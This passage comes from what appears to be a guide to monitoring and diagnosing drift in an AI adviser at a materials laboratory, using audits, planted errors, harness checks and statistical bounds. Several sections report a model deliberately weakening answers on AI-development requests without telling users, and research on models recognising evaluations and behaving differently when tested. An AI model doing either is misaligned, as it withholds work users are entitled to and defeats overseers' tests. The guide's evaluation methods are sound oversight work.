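(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

This p-value is one-sided, so it is valid only if she decided in advance to look for a preference in that direction. Otherwise she should double it to 0.041.

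The result shows that the adviser is probably better than the reference, but not whether the adviser has changed. She needs the same comparison from another season to judge that. If the adviser's 15 wins in spring fell to 9 in autumn, the one-sided p-value for the fall would be about 0.05, which is weak evidence at best. With 40 pairs each time, a fall from 30 to 18 would give about 0.006. The reference also has to win some of the comparisons, because otherwise the adviser could get much worse before the count changed.

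She can test for drift more directly by asking the adviser old questions again and comparing its stored spring answers with the new ones, without knowing which is which. She shouldn't use answers that she remembers. If the adviser hasn't changed, she should prefer each set about half the time, so preferring the spring answer in 15 of 20 pairs would be evidence of a decline, with the same p-value of 0.021. A test with 20 pairs will miss most moderate declines. If she would prefer the spring answer 65% of the time, her chance of choosing it at least 15 times is only 25%. With 100 pairs and a threshold of 59, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 91%.

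The acceptability marks serve a different purpose, which is to show whether her own standard has moved. For example:

| | Unacceptable in spring | Unacceptable in autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Frozen reference | 30% | 37% | +7 points |

The reference can't have got worse, so its 7-point rise must come from a stricter reviewer, harder requests or chance. That leaves only one point of the adviser's rise to explain. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction for 18 unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. For each model, they estimated the general monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted this rise from the model's own results. The correction reduced the models' average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

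But they had hundreds of thousands of votes. If the supervisor judged 100 schedules from each model in each season, the remaining one point would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so she could still miss a serious decline. She can remove one source of uncertainty by mixing in some of the reference's stored answers from spring. These questions and answers haven't changed, so if she rejects more of them than before, she has probably become stricter.

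### Plant known errors

To find out how many mistakes she misses, the supervisor can have a colleague plant some. The colleague adds errors to sound answers and slips them into the normal review queue. If she catches 21 of 30, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

The colleague should plant about two altered answers a week so that errors stay rare, so 30 will take 15 weeks. He must keep a list and withdraw each altered answer as soon as the supervisor has reviewed it, so that a false schedule never reaches the furnace. The engineers should know about the test, but not which answers are false. Knowing may make them more careful, which is good for the laboratory but makes the measured rate look slightly better than the usual one.

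*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used a similar design with 12 people who had teaching experience. An AI judge scored teaching videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers changed some of its scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that anybody had altered its scores. The participants' agreement ratings separated altered scores from correct ones with an AUC of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors, for reasons such as unclear consensus among the experts. The laboratory should likewise have a second engineer confirm that each planted error is an error.

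Planted errors should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. People may do better, but a missing tempering step is plausibly harder to notice than a wrong temperature. The colleague could make a third of the planted errors deletions and the rest wrong values, mixed units or claims that the cited data sheet doesn't support.

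The supervisor should also count the sound answers that she marks as wrong. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 30 planted errors.

The share of the adviser's mistakes that the supervisor catches affects how she should read the laboratory's error counts. If the adviser gives 200 answers in a week, 16 of them wrong, and she reviews all 200, she will find about 11 mistakes at a detection rate of 70%. If she learns where the adviser tends to slip and her rate rises to 90%, she will find about 14, and the adviser will seem to have got worse. If the adviser makes 22 mistakes in a week when she is busy and catches only half, she will again find 11 and see no change.

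She should therefore repeat the exercise, although with 30 errors she can detect only large changes in her performance. A rise from 21 errors caught to 27 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. A second reviewer may help more. If two engineers each caught 70% of errors, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 91%. Colleagues with the same training probably share some blind spots, so the true figure is likely to be lower. The laboratory can measure it by giving both engineers the same planted errors.

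## From an alarm to a diagnosis and a decision

One day in autumn, the adviser's replies at the materials laboratory became faster, and nobody minded. Four weeks later, the metric audit raised an alarm. The supervisor now has these readings:

| Signal | Baseline | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the fixed heat-treatment question | 34.1 s | 17.5 s |
| Daily probe sent directly to the model | Steady | Steady |
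| Audit through the harness | 270 of 300 (90%) | 252 of 300 (84%) |
| Audit sent directly to the model | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Sources opened per recommendation | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Before anybody tries to fix the adviser, the researcher should copy the session logs and the harness's configuration and switch off automatic updates, because otherwise the evidence may disappear.

There is little point in her asking the adviser whether it has changed. In November 2026, after users had accused Claude models of sabotaging their work, the software founder Drew Breunig pointed out that questioning a model about its conduct proves nothing. He wrote that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right (reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*).

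### How much several alarms prove together

Suppose the adviser gets worse in 5% of the periods the supervisor checks. A signal catches 80% of these declines and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other periods. In 1,000 periods there are 50 declines, and the signal catches 40 of them. It also fires in 47.5 of the 950 periods without a decline. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

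Several signals are easier to combine using odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a decline are 1 to 19. Each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16. After one alarm the odds are 16 to 19, which is the same 46%, and after a second they are 256 to 19, or 93%.

A quiet signal also changes the odds of a decline, multiplying them by 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, so one alarm and one quiet signal leave a 15% chance of a decline. This holds only if the quiet signal could have detected the change in question. The laboratory's direct probe bypasses the harness, so its steady readings are no evidence against a change in the harness.

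The 93% also depends on the two alarms being independent, and timing and log metrics rarely are. Some updates let an adviser reach the same answer with less reasoning and fewer documents. It then replies faster and opens fewer sources, so both metrics give a false alarm at once. For example, when OpenAI tested old versions of its coding tool Codex, it found that version 0.45 did equally well on a number of evaluations with about 10% fewer tokens (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

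Suppose the count of sources also gives an alarm in 50% of the cases where timing gives a false alarm, and in 90% of the cases where timing catches a real decline. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and the probability of a real decline rises from 46% to 60% instead of to 93%.

The supervisor can look for such overlap in her baseline. If two signals are independent and each gives a false alarm on 5% of days, both should give one on about one quiet day in 400. If both do so several times in 100 days, she should count them as little more than one signal. In the example, that makes the timing and the sources roughly one alarm. The audit is a better second alarm because it measures whether the answers are right. On these illustrative figures, she can be about 93% sure that the adviser has got worse, but she still doesn't know why.

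### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and they rule out explanations that would make the later ones misleading.

She starts by repeating the measurement over several days and at different hours, because one run can easily mislead. In the small trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change may have been the cause, but with only three to five runs per prompt, the difference could have been ordinary variation. In the laboratory, the second audit through the harness gives 250 out of 300, so the fall is probably real.

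Next she looks at the controls. The frozen reference got 211 problems right in spring and gets 209 now, so the test and the marking are probably sound. The control endpoint responds as quickly as before, so the laboratory's own connection is unlikely to have caused any change in timing.

The third check is whether the questions have changed. The audit and the timing test use fixed questions, but the count of sources comes from the engineers' real requests, and they may have started pasting in the data themselves. She can settle this by counting the sources opened during the audit runs. If that number has halved too, the engineers' habits aren't the reason. The engineers' set-up can also change. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, Tibo's team found that sessions were about as long as before but users had connected more external tools. The team recommends minimal set-ups because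 they did better in its evaluations.

Then she compares the model's scores on the same problems with and without the harness. Both runs should use the same provider route, since a server fault may affect only one route. If both scores had fallen, she would suspect the model or the servers. Here only the score with the harness has fallen, so the harness is the most likely cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions three examples of harness changes from 2025, in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

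Once she suspects the harness, she can restore its old settings one at a time and repeat the audit after each. If the laboratory has installed 16 updates since spring, she can save time by testing the version after the eighth, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Four audits will find the faulty update if there is only one and its effect lasts. OpenAI tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, as well as two months of prompt changes, and concluded that neither had caused a decline.

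Testing settings one at a time can miss a fault that two of them cause together. Anthropic found that the length limit it added to Claude Code in April 2026 hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. The supervisor should also restore all the old settings at once. If that repairs the score but restoring any single setting does not, she should try restoring them in pairs.

The last check is to test an earlier snapshot, if one is still available. This is most useful when the direct score has fallen. If the old snapshot still scores 90% on the same route and the new one scores 84%, the new model is the likely cause. If both have fallen, she should suspect the servers. She can't narrow the cause much further from outside, because a customer normally sees none of the infrastructure changes that can affect a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues list driver versions, the choice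 of graphics card, compiler optimisations and misrouted requests among these changes. In the example, the direct score hasn't fallen, so she can skip this check.

### Testing the explanation

The readings suggest that someone has lowered the harness's default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. With less reasoning, the adviser would answer sooner, open fewer documents and make more mistakes, while responses to direct requests with fixed settings would not change.

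At least two other faults would look similar. The harness may have switched to a smaller model, or its file search may have stopped finding some of the data sheets.

The log helps with the first of these. A smaller model would probably produce tokens faster, but the rate is still 60 a second. The fixed question now uses about 500 reasoning tokens instead of 1,500. If the laboratory can record the harness's requests, it may be able to read the effort setting directly. Claude Code, for example, passes it to Anthropic's API as a parameter.

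The decisive test is to run the 300 problems through the harness twice, once with the effort setting left blank and once with it set explicitly to its old level. The script should alternate between the two settings so that a temporary problem with the provider's servers affects both equally. If lowered effort is the cause, the explicit setting should bring the score back to about 90%.

Suppose the adviser gets 251 problems right with the setting blank and 269 with the old level. Of the 44 problems where the two runs differ, it gets 31 right only with the old level and 13 right only with the setting blank. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which supports the explanation.

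A result of about 252 at both settings would refute it. With 44 differing results, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4.3 to +4.3 points, which excludes a six-point recovery. The supervisor would then have to investigate the model name and the file search.

Even if the score recovers fully, extra reasoning might be compensating for a different fault. She can check this by lowering the effort in the direct run. If the direct score also drops to about 84%, lowered effort is enough to explain the whole decline. If it stays at 90%, something else in the harness must be involved.

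In the example, the direct score drops to 253. With the old setting restored, the harness takes about 34 seconds again and the adviser opens 2.9 sources per recommendation.

### Patterns and their rival explanations

Other combinations of signals point to other causes, but each has at least one plausible rival:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
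| Score falls through the harness only; faster replies, less reasoning | Lowered effort setting | The harness now uses a smaller model | Set the effort explicitly; check the model identifier and token rate |
| Both scores fall and the probe fires; the reference is steady | New model or a server fault | A new answer format that the marking script rejects | Remove extra text and mark again, then try an earlier snapshot |
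| Adviser and reference both fall | A fault in the test or the marking | The adviser got worse just as the laboratory changed the reference's hardware | Mark stored replies again |
| The probe fires but the scores are steady | A harmless change, such as new hardware | A decline in work the test doesn't cover | Test new problems from each type of work |
| Replies are slower but the scores are steady | Queues or the network | Longer answers, or prompts that miss the cache | Compare token counts and the control endpoint |
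| Errors rise late in long sessions | Lost context | Harder questions tend to come late | Repeat the request in a fresh session with the facts restated |
| One engineer gets bad answers; the averages are steady | A faulty server | That engineer's work is harder | Send the same requests from a colleague's account |
| Only one subject gets worse | A new restriction on that subject | Harder questions on that subject | Repeat old questions on that subject |
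| Complaints rise but every measurement is steady | The reviewers' standards have risen | An intermittent fault that the tests missed | Compare old and new answers blind |

The row about a single subject has a precedent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user, while requests about cybersecurity and biology went openly to a less powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure was in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

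Fortune reported that Anthropic had estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the materials laboratory's 10,400 requests a year were typical, about three a year would be affected, too few to show up in any average. A laboratory that worked on AI training systems would have had many more of its answers weakened.

### Partial and intermittent faults

The checks work best on a single, lasting change that affects everybody. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults that were none of these. Anthropic's postmortem gives the details:

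| Fault | Period | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and completed it on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| A faulty setting made some very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own platform only |
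| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose half the answers that would have been right come out wrong when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an audit of 300 problems would lose about one right answer. An audit run during the worst hour would lose about 22, or seven percentage points, but a weekly audit could easily miss that hour.

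About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them would have been affected more than others because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server.

That tendency makes a server fault easy to confuse with lost context. An engineer who opened a new session might reach a healthy server, get a good answer and conclude that the old session had become too long. A better test is to copy the entire conversation into the new session. If the answer improves even though the context is the same, a server fault becomes more likely. The engineer should repeat the test several times, because answers vary even when the server is healthy.

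The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. It affected only certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. When they removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed the deeper bug. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as well. The supervisor can likewise undo a suspect change to a setting without first confirming that it is at fault, if doing so would cause little disruption.

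Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the load-balancing change spread the first fault, but the company didn't immediately connect the two because the change was routine. The laboratory should therefore keep a dated list of every change to its own harness, accounts and network, even those that seem irrelevant.

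Sometimes there is no single cause. In October 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to work full-time on the complaints about Codex. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of variables, then tested one hypothesis after another. It found slightly worse results on some older hardware, answers that became less accurate each time a session was compacted, and a bug that could make the model change language mid-sentence, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. None of these was large enough to explain a consistent decline.

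The team also missed at least one fault, according to the developer John Zachary Fitch. By his account, a Codex release of 1 October 2025 meant that programs started by Codex no longer had the same environment variables (inherited settings) as the user's shell. The fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on certain set-ups. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. So a supervisor who can reproduce a fault on the laboratory's own machines should take it seriously, even if the provider has investigated and found nothing.

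### Which advice to suspend

The supervisor can restrict the adviser's use before she has a diagnosis. Wrong answers on the audit have risen from 30 to 48. If mistakes in the laboratory's ordinary work have risen in proportion, there are now about 26 a week instead of 16.

How much an extra mistake matters depends on what the engineers do with the advice. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends setting a separate threshold in advance for each category of risk. Its example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% for database code, correct formatting every time and no security violations. If the model misses a threshold, the users change the prompt or the workflow, or switch to a fallback, and then test again. The paper describes its own thresholds as based on intuition, but agreeing on thresholds in advance at least prevents an argument about them when an alarm occurs.

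The laboratory's rules might look like this:

| Advice | Likely result of a mistake | Until the supervisor finds the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-treatment schedules | A ruined batch, or a part that fails in service | Stop using the harness; send requests directly with fixed settings, and have an engineer check every schedule |
| Simulation code | Usually a failed test | Continue, provided the code has tests |
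| Checks of derivations | An error in a published paper | Use only as a second opinion |

The direct route is a reasonable fallback here because it still scores 90%. The engineers will have to paste in the data sheets themselves, since the direct route has no file search.

### How far back to recheck

The supervisor should recheck the advice given since the last reading she knows was good, not just since the day of the alarm. The drop in reasoning tokens dates the change to four weeks before the alarm, so about 800 pieces of advice are in doubt. Without that date, she would have to go back to the last audit the adviser passed, which could mean rechecking 2,600 pieces if the laboratory ran audits only once a quarter.

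She should start with advice that someone has already used and where a mistake would be expensive. Suppose 90 of the 800 are schedules that have gone to the furnace. An engineer checks all 90 and a random sample of 100 from the other 710. If 13 of the 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 8% to 21%, which means roughly 55 to 150 mistakes among the 710. That would justify checking more of them.

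The restored adviser can help to decide which. *RADE* (2026), a framework for the safe use of language models, measures the effect of an update by the share of requests whose outcome changes:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t gives for request x. *RADE* defines the outcome as the type of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person, and warns that D can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of response stays the same. The laboratory should therefore define the outcome more narrowly, for instance as a temperature and time within a set tolerance.

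A changed outcome is a reason to inspect the request, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. In the paired audit, 42 of 300 results changed, so D was 14%. If a script resent the 800 old requests and the same share of outcomes changed, an engineer would have about 112 to inspect. But comparing outcomes finds only some of the mistakes. Of the 48 wrong answers in the autumn audit, 30 had been right in spring. The other 18 were wrong both times, so a comparison would have missed them.

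### What to send the provider

In both of its postmortems, Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults, and in 2026 it singled out specific, reproducible examples as helpful. A general complaint that the advice has become worse is much less useful.

The supervisor should send the shortest request that shows the problem, with the number of failures and attempts ("7 of 20 on Tuesday, 1 of 20 in spring"). She should add the times in UTC, any request identifiers, the route, the model identifiers requested and returned, the harness version and the settings. A similar request that still works also helps, as does a list of the causes she has already ruled out. She should remove confidential data, and use a new problem instead of one from the audit so that the audit's problems don't leak.

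Using the product's own feedback command also helps. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. After OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex during its investigation, engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it.

In the example, the provider may reply that the new default was deliberate. The report is still worth sending because Anthropic reversed its own lower default after users objected.

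### What to show before use resumes

The supervisor should write down the conditions for resuming before she sees the new results, or she may be tempted to accept whatever the adviser achieves. A return to the baseline score is an obvious condition, but 300 problems can't establish it precisely. If the restored adviser gets exactly 270 right again and about 14% of individual results change, the 95% interval for the difference from the baseline extends about four points either side of zero. To rule out a fall of more than three points, she would need about 600 paired problems.

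*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The fresh set is especially important after an investigation, because the engineers have just spent days tuning the harness against the same 300 problems. The signals that first moved should also be back to normal. If the score recovered but the adviser still opened half as many sources as before, she would want to know why.

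She can then bring the adviser back in stages. After Claude Code's faults in 2026, Anthropic said it would gradually introduce changes that might make the product less intelligent, and observe them for a time before full release. In the laboratory, code and derivations can return to normal first. Heat-treatment schedules can follow, with an engineer checking every one for the first two weeks. If she never finds the cause, she should keep the schedules on the direct route for longer, because an intermittent fault can return after one good audit.

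The permanent fix for the fault in the example is to set the reasoning effort explicitly in the harness, record the setting in the log and start a new baseline. Replies will then take about 34 seconds again, and the supervisor should tell the engineers why, or someone may lower the setting to save time.

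## What no routine signal will show

With the old reasoning effort restored, every signal at the materials laboratory returns to its baseline. The supervisor can fairly conclude that the adviser works about as well as it did in spring, but not that its next schedule is safe to use. The adviser may still have faults that are too rare for her tests to catch, that her tests don't cover, or that were already there when she took the baseline.

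### Rare faults

In the spring audit, the adviser got 30 of 300 problems wrong. Suppose none of these mistakes was dangerous: some schedules would have left a part too soft, but none would have made it crack in service. The adviser could still give dangerous advice now and then. If it does so with probability p, and the problems are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in 300 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

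(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The clean result is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, or two dangerous recommendations in a week of 200 and about 100 a year. The true rate may be far lower.

For small p, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no deaths, and refers them to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

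To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the supervisor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers, or about 4,700 with one. The tokens for 3,000 answers would cost only about $70. But if two engineers each spend half an hour on every new problem, preparing another 2,700 problems takes 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Running the same 300 problems ten times takes much less work, but it shows only how the adviser varies on those problems.

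If only 100 of the 300 problems ask for schedules, the clean result limits the dangerous rate among schedules to about 3%, not 1%. Calculating a separate 1% limit for each of five kinds of danger and adding them up to 5% overstates the limit, because a test in which none of the five appeared supports a limit of 1% for all of them together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

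Ordinary work can supply more tests. The engineers review 150 recommendations a week, so in 20 weeks they review 3,000. If they find nothing dangerous, and would have caught 70% of dangerous advice, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice is 0.1% / 0.7 ≈ 0.14%. But if the adviser changed during those 20 weeks, this figure is an average over different versions.

A script that applies a fixed rule to every schedule is better than any sample for catching dangers that the supervisor can name in advance. It could, for example, reject every soak above the furnace's limit. An engineer might need a day to write the script, and it won't catch a danger that nobody thought of.

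### Subjects the test leaves out

Suppose none of the 300 audit problems concerns titanium, and an update makes all the adviser's titanium advice wrong. If titanium accounts for 10 of the 200 weekly requests, the number of wrong answers rises from 16 to about 25 a week, while the audit score stays at 270. A sensitive probe might show that something had changed, but not that titanium was the problem.

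Drawing the test problems at random from the log helps with common subjects but less with rare ones. If a subject makes up 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 will contain three problems on it on average, and about 5% of such samples will contain none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even if the adviser went from right to wrong on all three, its total score would fall only from 270 to 267. The supervisor should therefore include a minimum number of problems on any subject where mistakes would be serious, and track those scores separately.

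A test can also leave out a kind of task. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an AI system that analyses data, searches the literature and writes up its conclusions. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

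The percentages imply that only 19 statements fell into the last row, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The study also comes from the system's developer, Edison Scientific. Still, a laboratory that tested only the calculations and literature searches would have had no warning that the conclusions might be much weaker. The materials laboratory should therefore test the adviser's final recommendations as well as its numbers.

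The best remedy is to rotate the problems. Each quarter, the supervisor could replace 30 of the 300 with problems from recent requests, which would take two engineers about 15 hours each. She should run the new problems alongside the old ones for one audit before retiring the old ones they replace, so that the next audit has earlier results for the new problems to compare with.

### Errors present from the start

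A drift signal compares the adviser's behaviour now with its behaviour earlier, so it can't reveal an error that never changes. In the autumn audit, the adviser got 18 problems wrong both times, and McNemar's test excluded all of them. Those errors still lowered the score, but an error that also appears in the answer key doesn't.

The audit's Larson–Miller question used a constant of 20, which is conventional for steels, but the best value varies between alloys. Suppose the laboratory's own test data for this steel fit a constant of 30:

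823 × (30 + 3) = 873 × (30 + log₁₀ t), so log₁₀ t ≈ 1.11 and t ≈ 13 hours

An engineer who relied on the original answer of 48 hours would leave the part at 600 °C almost four times too long. But if the adviser and the engineers who wrote the answer key all use 20 out of habit, the 48-hour answer will pass every audit.

In *vibe physics*, Schwartz describes a real error that looked just as natural. In December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory, his own speciality at Harvard. Claude copied a formula from a different physical system without adapting it, which made it wrong, and the rest of the paper depended on it. Claude did not find the error by itself, and Schwartz missed it at first, then needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem.

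Asking other models to check the work takes little effort, and Litvak found that different systems catch partly different errors. But models can agree and still be wrong. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations and still found a few places where all three had missed terms. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired and that passed three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex before OSVerify, a checking tool, found an error that broke the proof. This account comes from the tool's makers, who have a reason to pick cases where it did well.

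A better check uses a method or data that the adviser did not use. An engineer could refit the Larson–Miller constant to the laboratory's own test results in perhaps two hours. For many schedules, a physical measurement is even better. The engineers can heat-treat a small test piece with the batch and measure its hardness the same day. Creep (slow deformation under load at high temperature) is harder to check this way. A 1,000-hour test takes six weeks, and the engineers would need the formula they are checking to interpret a shorter test at a higher temperature.

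### Tests that differ from real use

Each audit problem contains all the facts the adviser needs and starts a fresh session. In daily work, engineers' requests are often vague, and important facts may emerge only after several exchanges. The adviser can therefore do better in the audit simply because the audit is easier.

Some models can also tell that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the models they studied were less likely to misbehave covertly when they were aware of being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Li and colleagues consider this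 an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They did not measure whether the models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

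A model's visible reasoning is not much help in finding out whether it recognises a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning records under every condition. Since visible reasoning is incomplete, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished evaluation from real use at some stage of their internal processing.

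The audit is still worth running, because a model can recognise a test and do the same work on it anyway. If the adviser recognises the audit equally well in spring and autumn, a fall in the score is good evidence of a decline. A steady score is weaker evidence that the adviser's real work has stayed the same. If the score rises after an update, the adviser may have improved only on problems that look like tests.

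The remedy is to check real work as well. Each week, an engineer could pick ten answers at random from the log of those already given and check them fully, which would take five hours at half an hour each. Over a quarter he would check 130 answers, and at the laboratory's usual error rate of 8% he should find about 10 mistakes. If he found 20 instead, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 10% to 23%, so the audit would be understating the adviser's error rate on real work.

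### Advice the supervisor cannot grade

These remedies all require someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When the advice is close to original research, even specialists need a long time to do this.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten research problems in mathematics whose solutions were not yet public. They recruited 30 experts to grade the 39 AI solutions at a two-day meeting, with two or three referees for each solution. If all 30 attended both days, the grading took about 60 working days, or a day and a half per solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution. But the referees often found solutions that treated the routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, or that cited papers for results those papers did not contain. *Pseudo-Formalization for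 Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs to test a method for checking proofs automatically. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and none in the other three.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on people with even more specific knowledge. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. Both rejected the agents' work. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then claimed no useful signal existed. The grading took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, which may have made them harsher. AI reviewers raised many of the same faults, but listed the fatal ones among minor ones. A supervisor can use such a list to decide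 where to look, but she still needs an expert to judge which faults matter.

Expert review doesn't catch everything either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held. Reviewers should also ask for more than the finished text. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined 117 papers written by AI agents and found that they could look competitive when reviewers saw only the manuscript.

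The more work the AI produces, the longer it takes to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that one person would need about 160 working days to review 53 potential papers and experimental programmes, at three days each. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked, but they point out that some could remain.

Checking can still take much less time than doing the work unaided. Schwartz spent about a week getting the results right and finished the project in two weeks, compared with the three to five months he thinks he would have needed alone. But he had deliberately chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

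Suppose the materials laboratory's adviser recommends an alloy for use in a coolant that none of the engineers knows. The supervisor could hire a corrosion specialist for a day or two. It would be cheaper to ask the adviser for a prediction that an experiment could refute, such as how much mass a small sample will lose after a week in the coolant. *When AI Does Science* (2025) similarly tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated in radiation biology, comparing the genes Kosmos had singled out with random genes, and the results were mixed. The engineers don't have to follow the adviser's reasoning to see that a prediction has failed. A successful prediction is weaker evidence, since a week in the coolant may not reveal damage that takes years. If the laboratory can afford neither the specialist nor the experiment, it should not use the alloy on the adviser's word.

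### Check in proportion to the consequences

No laboratory can check 200 recommendations a week as thoroughly as a research paper. In purely financial terms, a check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the share of mistakes that the check catches, L the loss from using wrong advice and c the cost of the check. Suppose an engineer's half-hour check costs $50 and catches 70% of mistakes:

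| Advice | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation code that has automated tests | 8% | $100 | $5.60 |
| A schedule for an ordinary batch | 8% | $5,000 | $280 |
| A schedule for a part whose failure would shut down a plant | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $700 |

The code isn't worth checking manually, but both schedules are. For the plant part, the check pays for itself even if only one schedule in a thousand contains a mistake of that kind. Routine signals that show no problem can justify a lower estimate of p, but they don't change L. Even a clean audit of 300 problems leaves an upper limit on p of about 1%. At that rate, checking this schedule would be worth up to $7,000, enough to pay for a second engineer's calculation and a measured test piece. Where a mistake could injure someone, the laboratory should require both, whatever the formula gives.

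After the first two weeks back in service, the engineers can therefore stop checking exploratory schedules, but they should keep checking every schedule that goes to the furnace. There were 90 of these in four weeks, so the half-hour checks will take about 11 hours a week. If the laboratory can't spare the time, it should use the adviser for fewer schedules.
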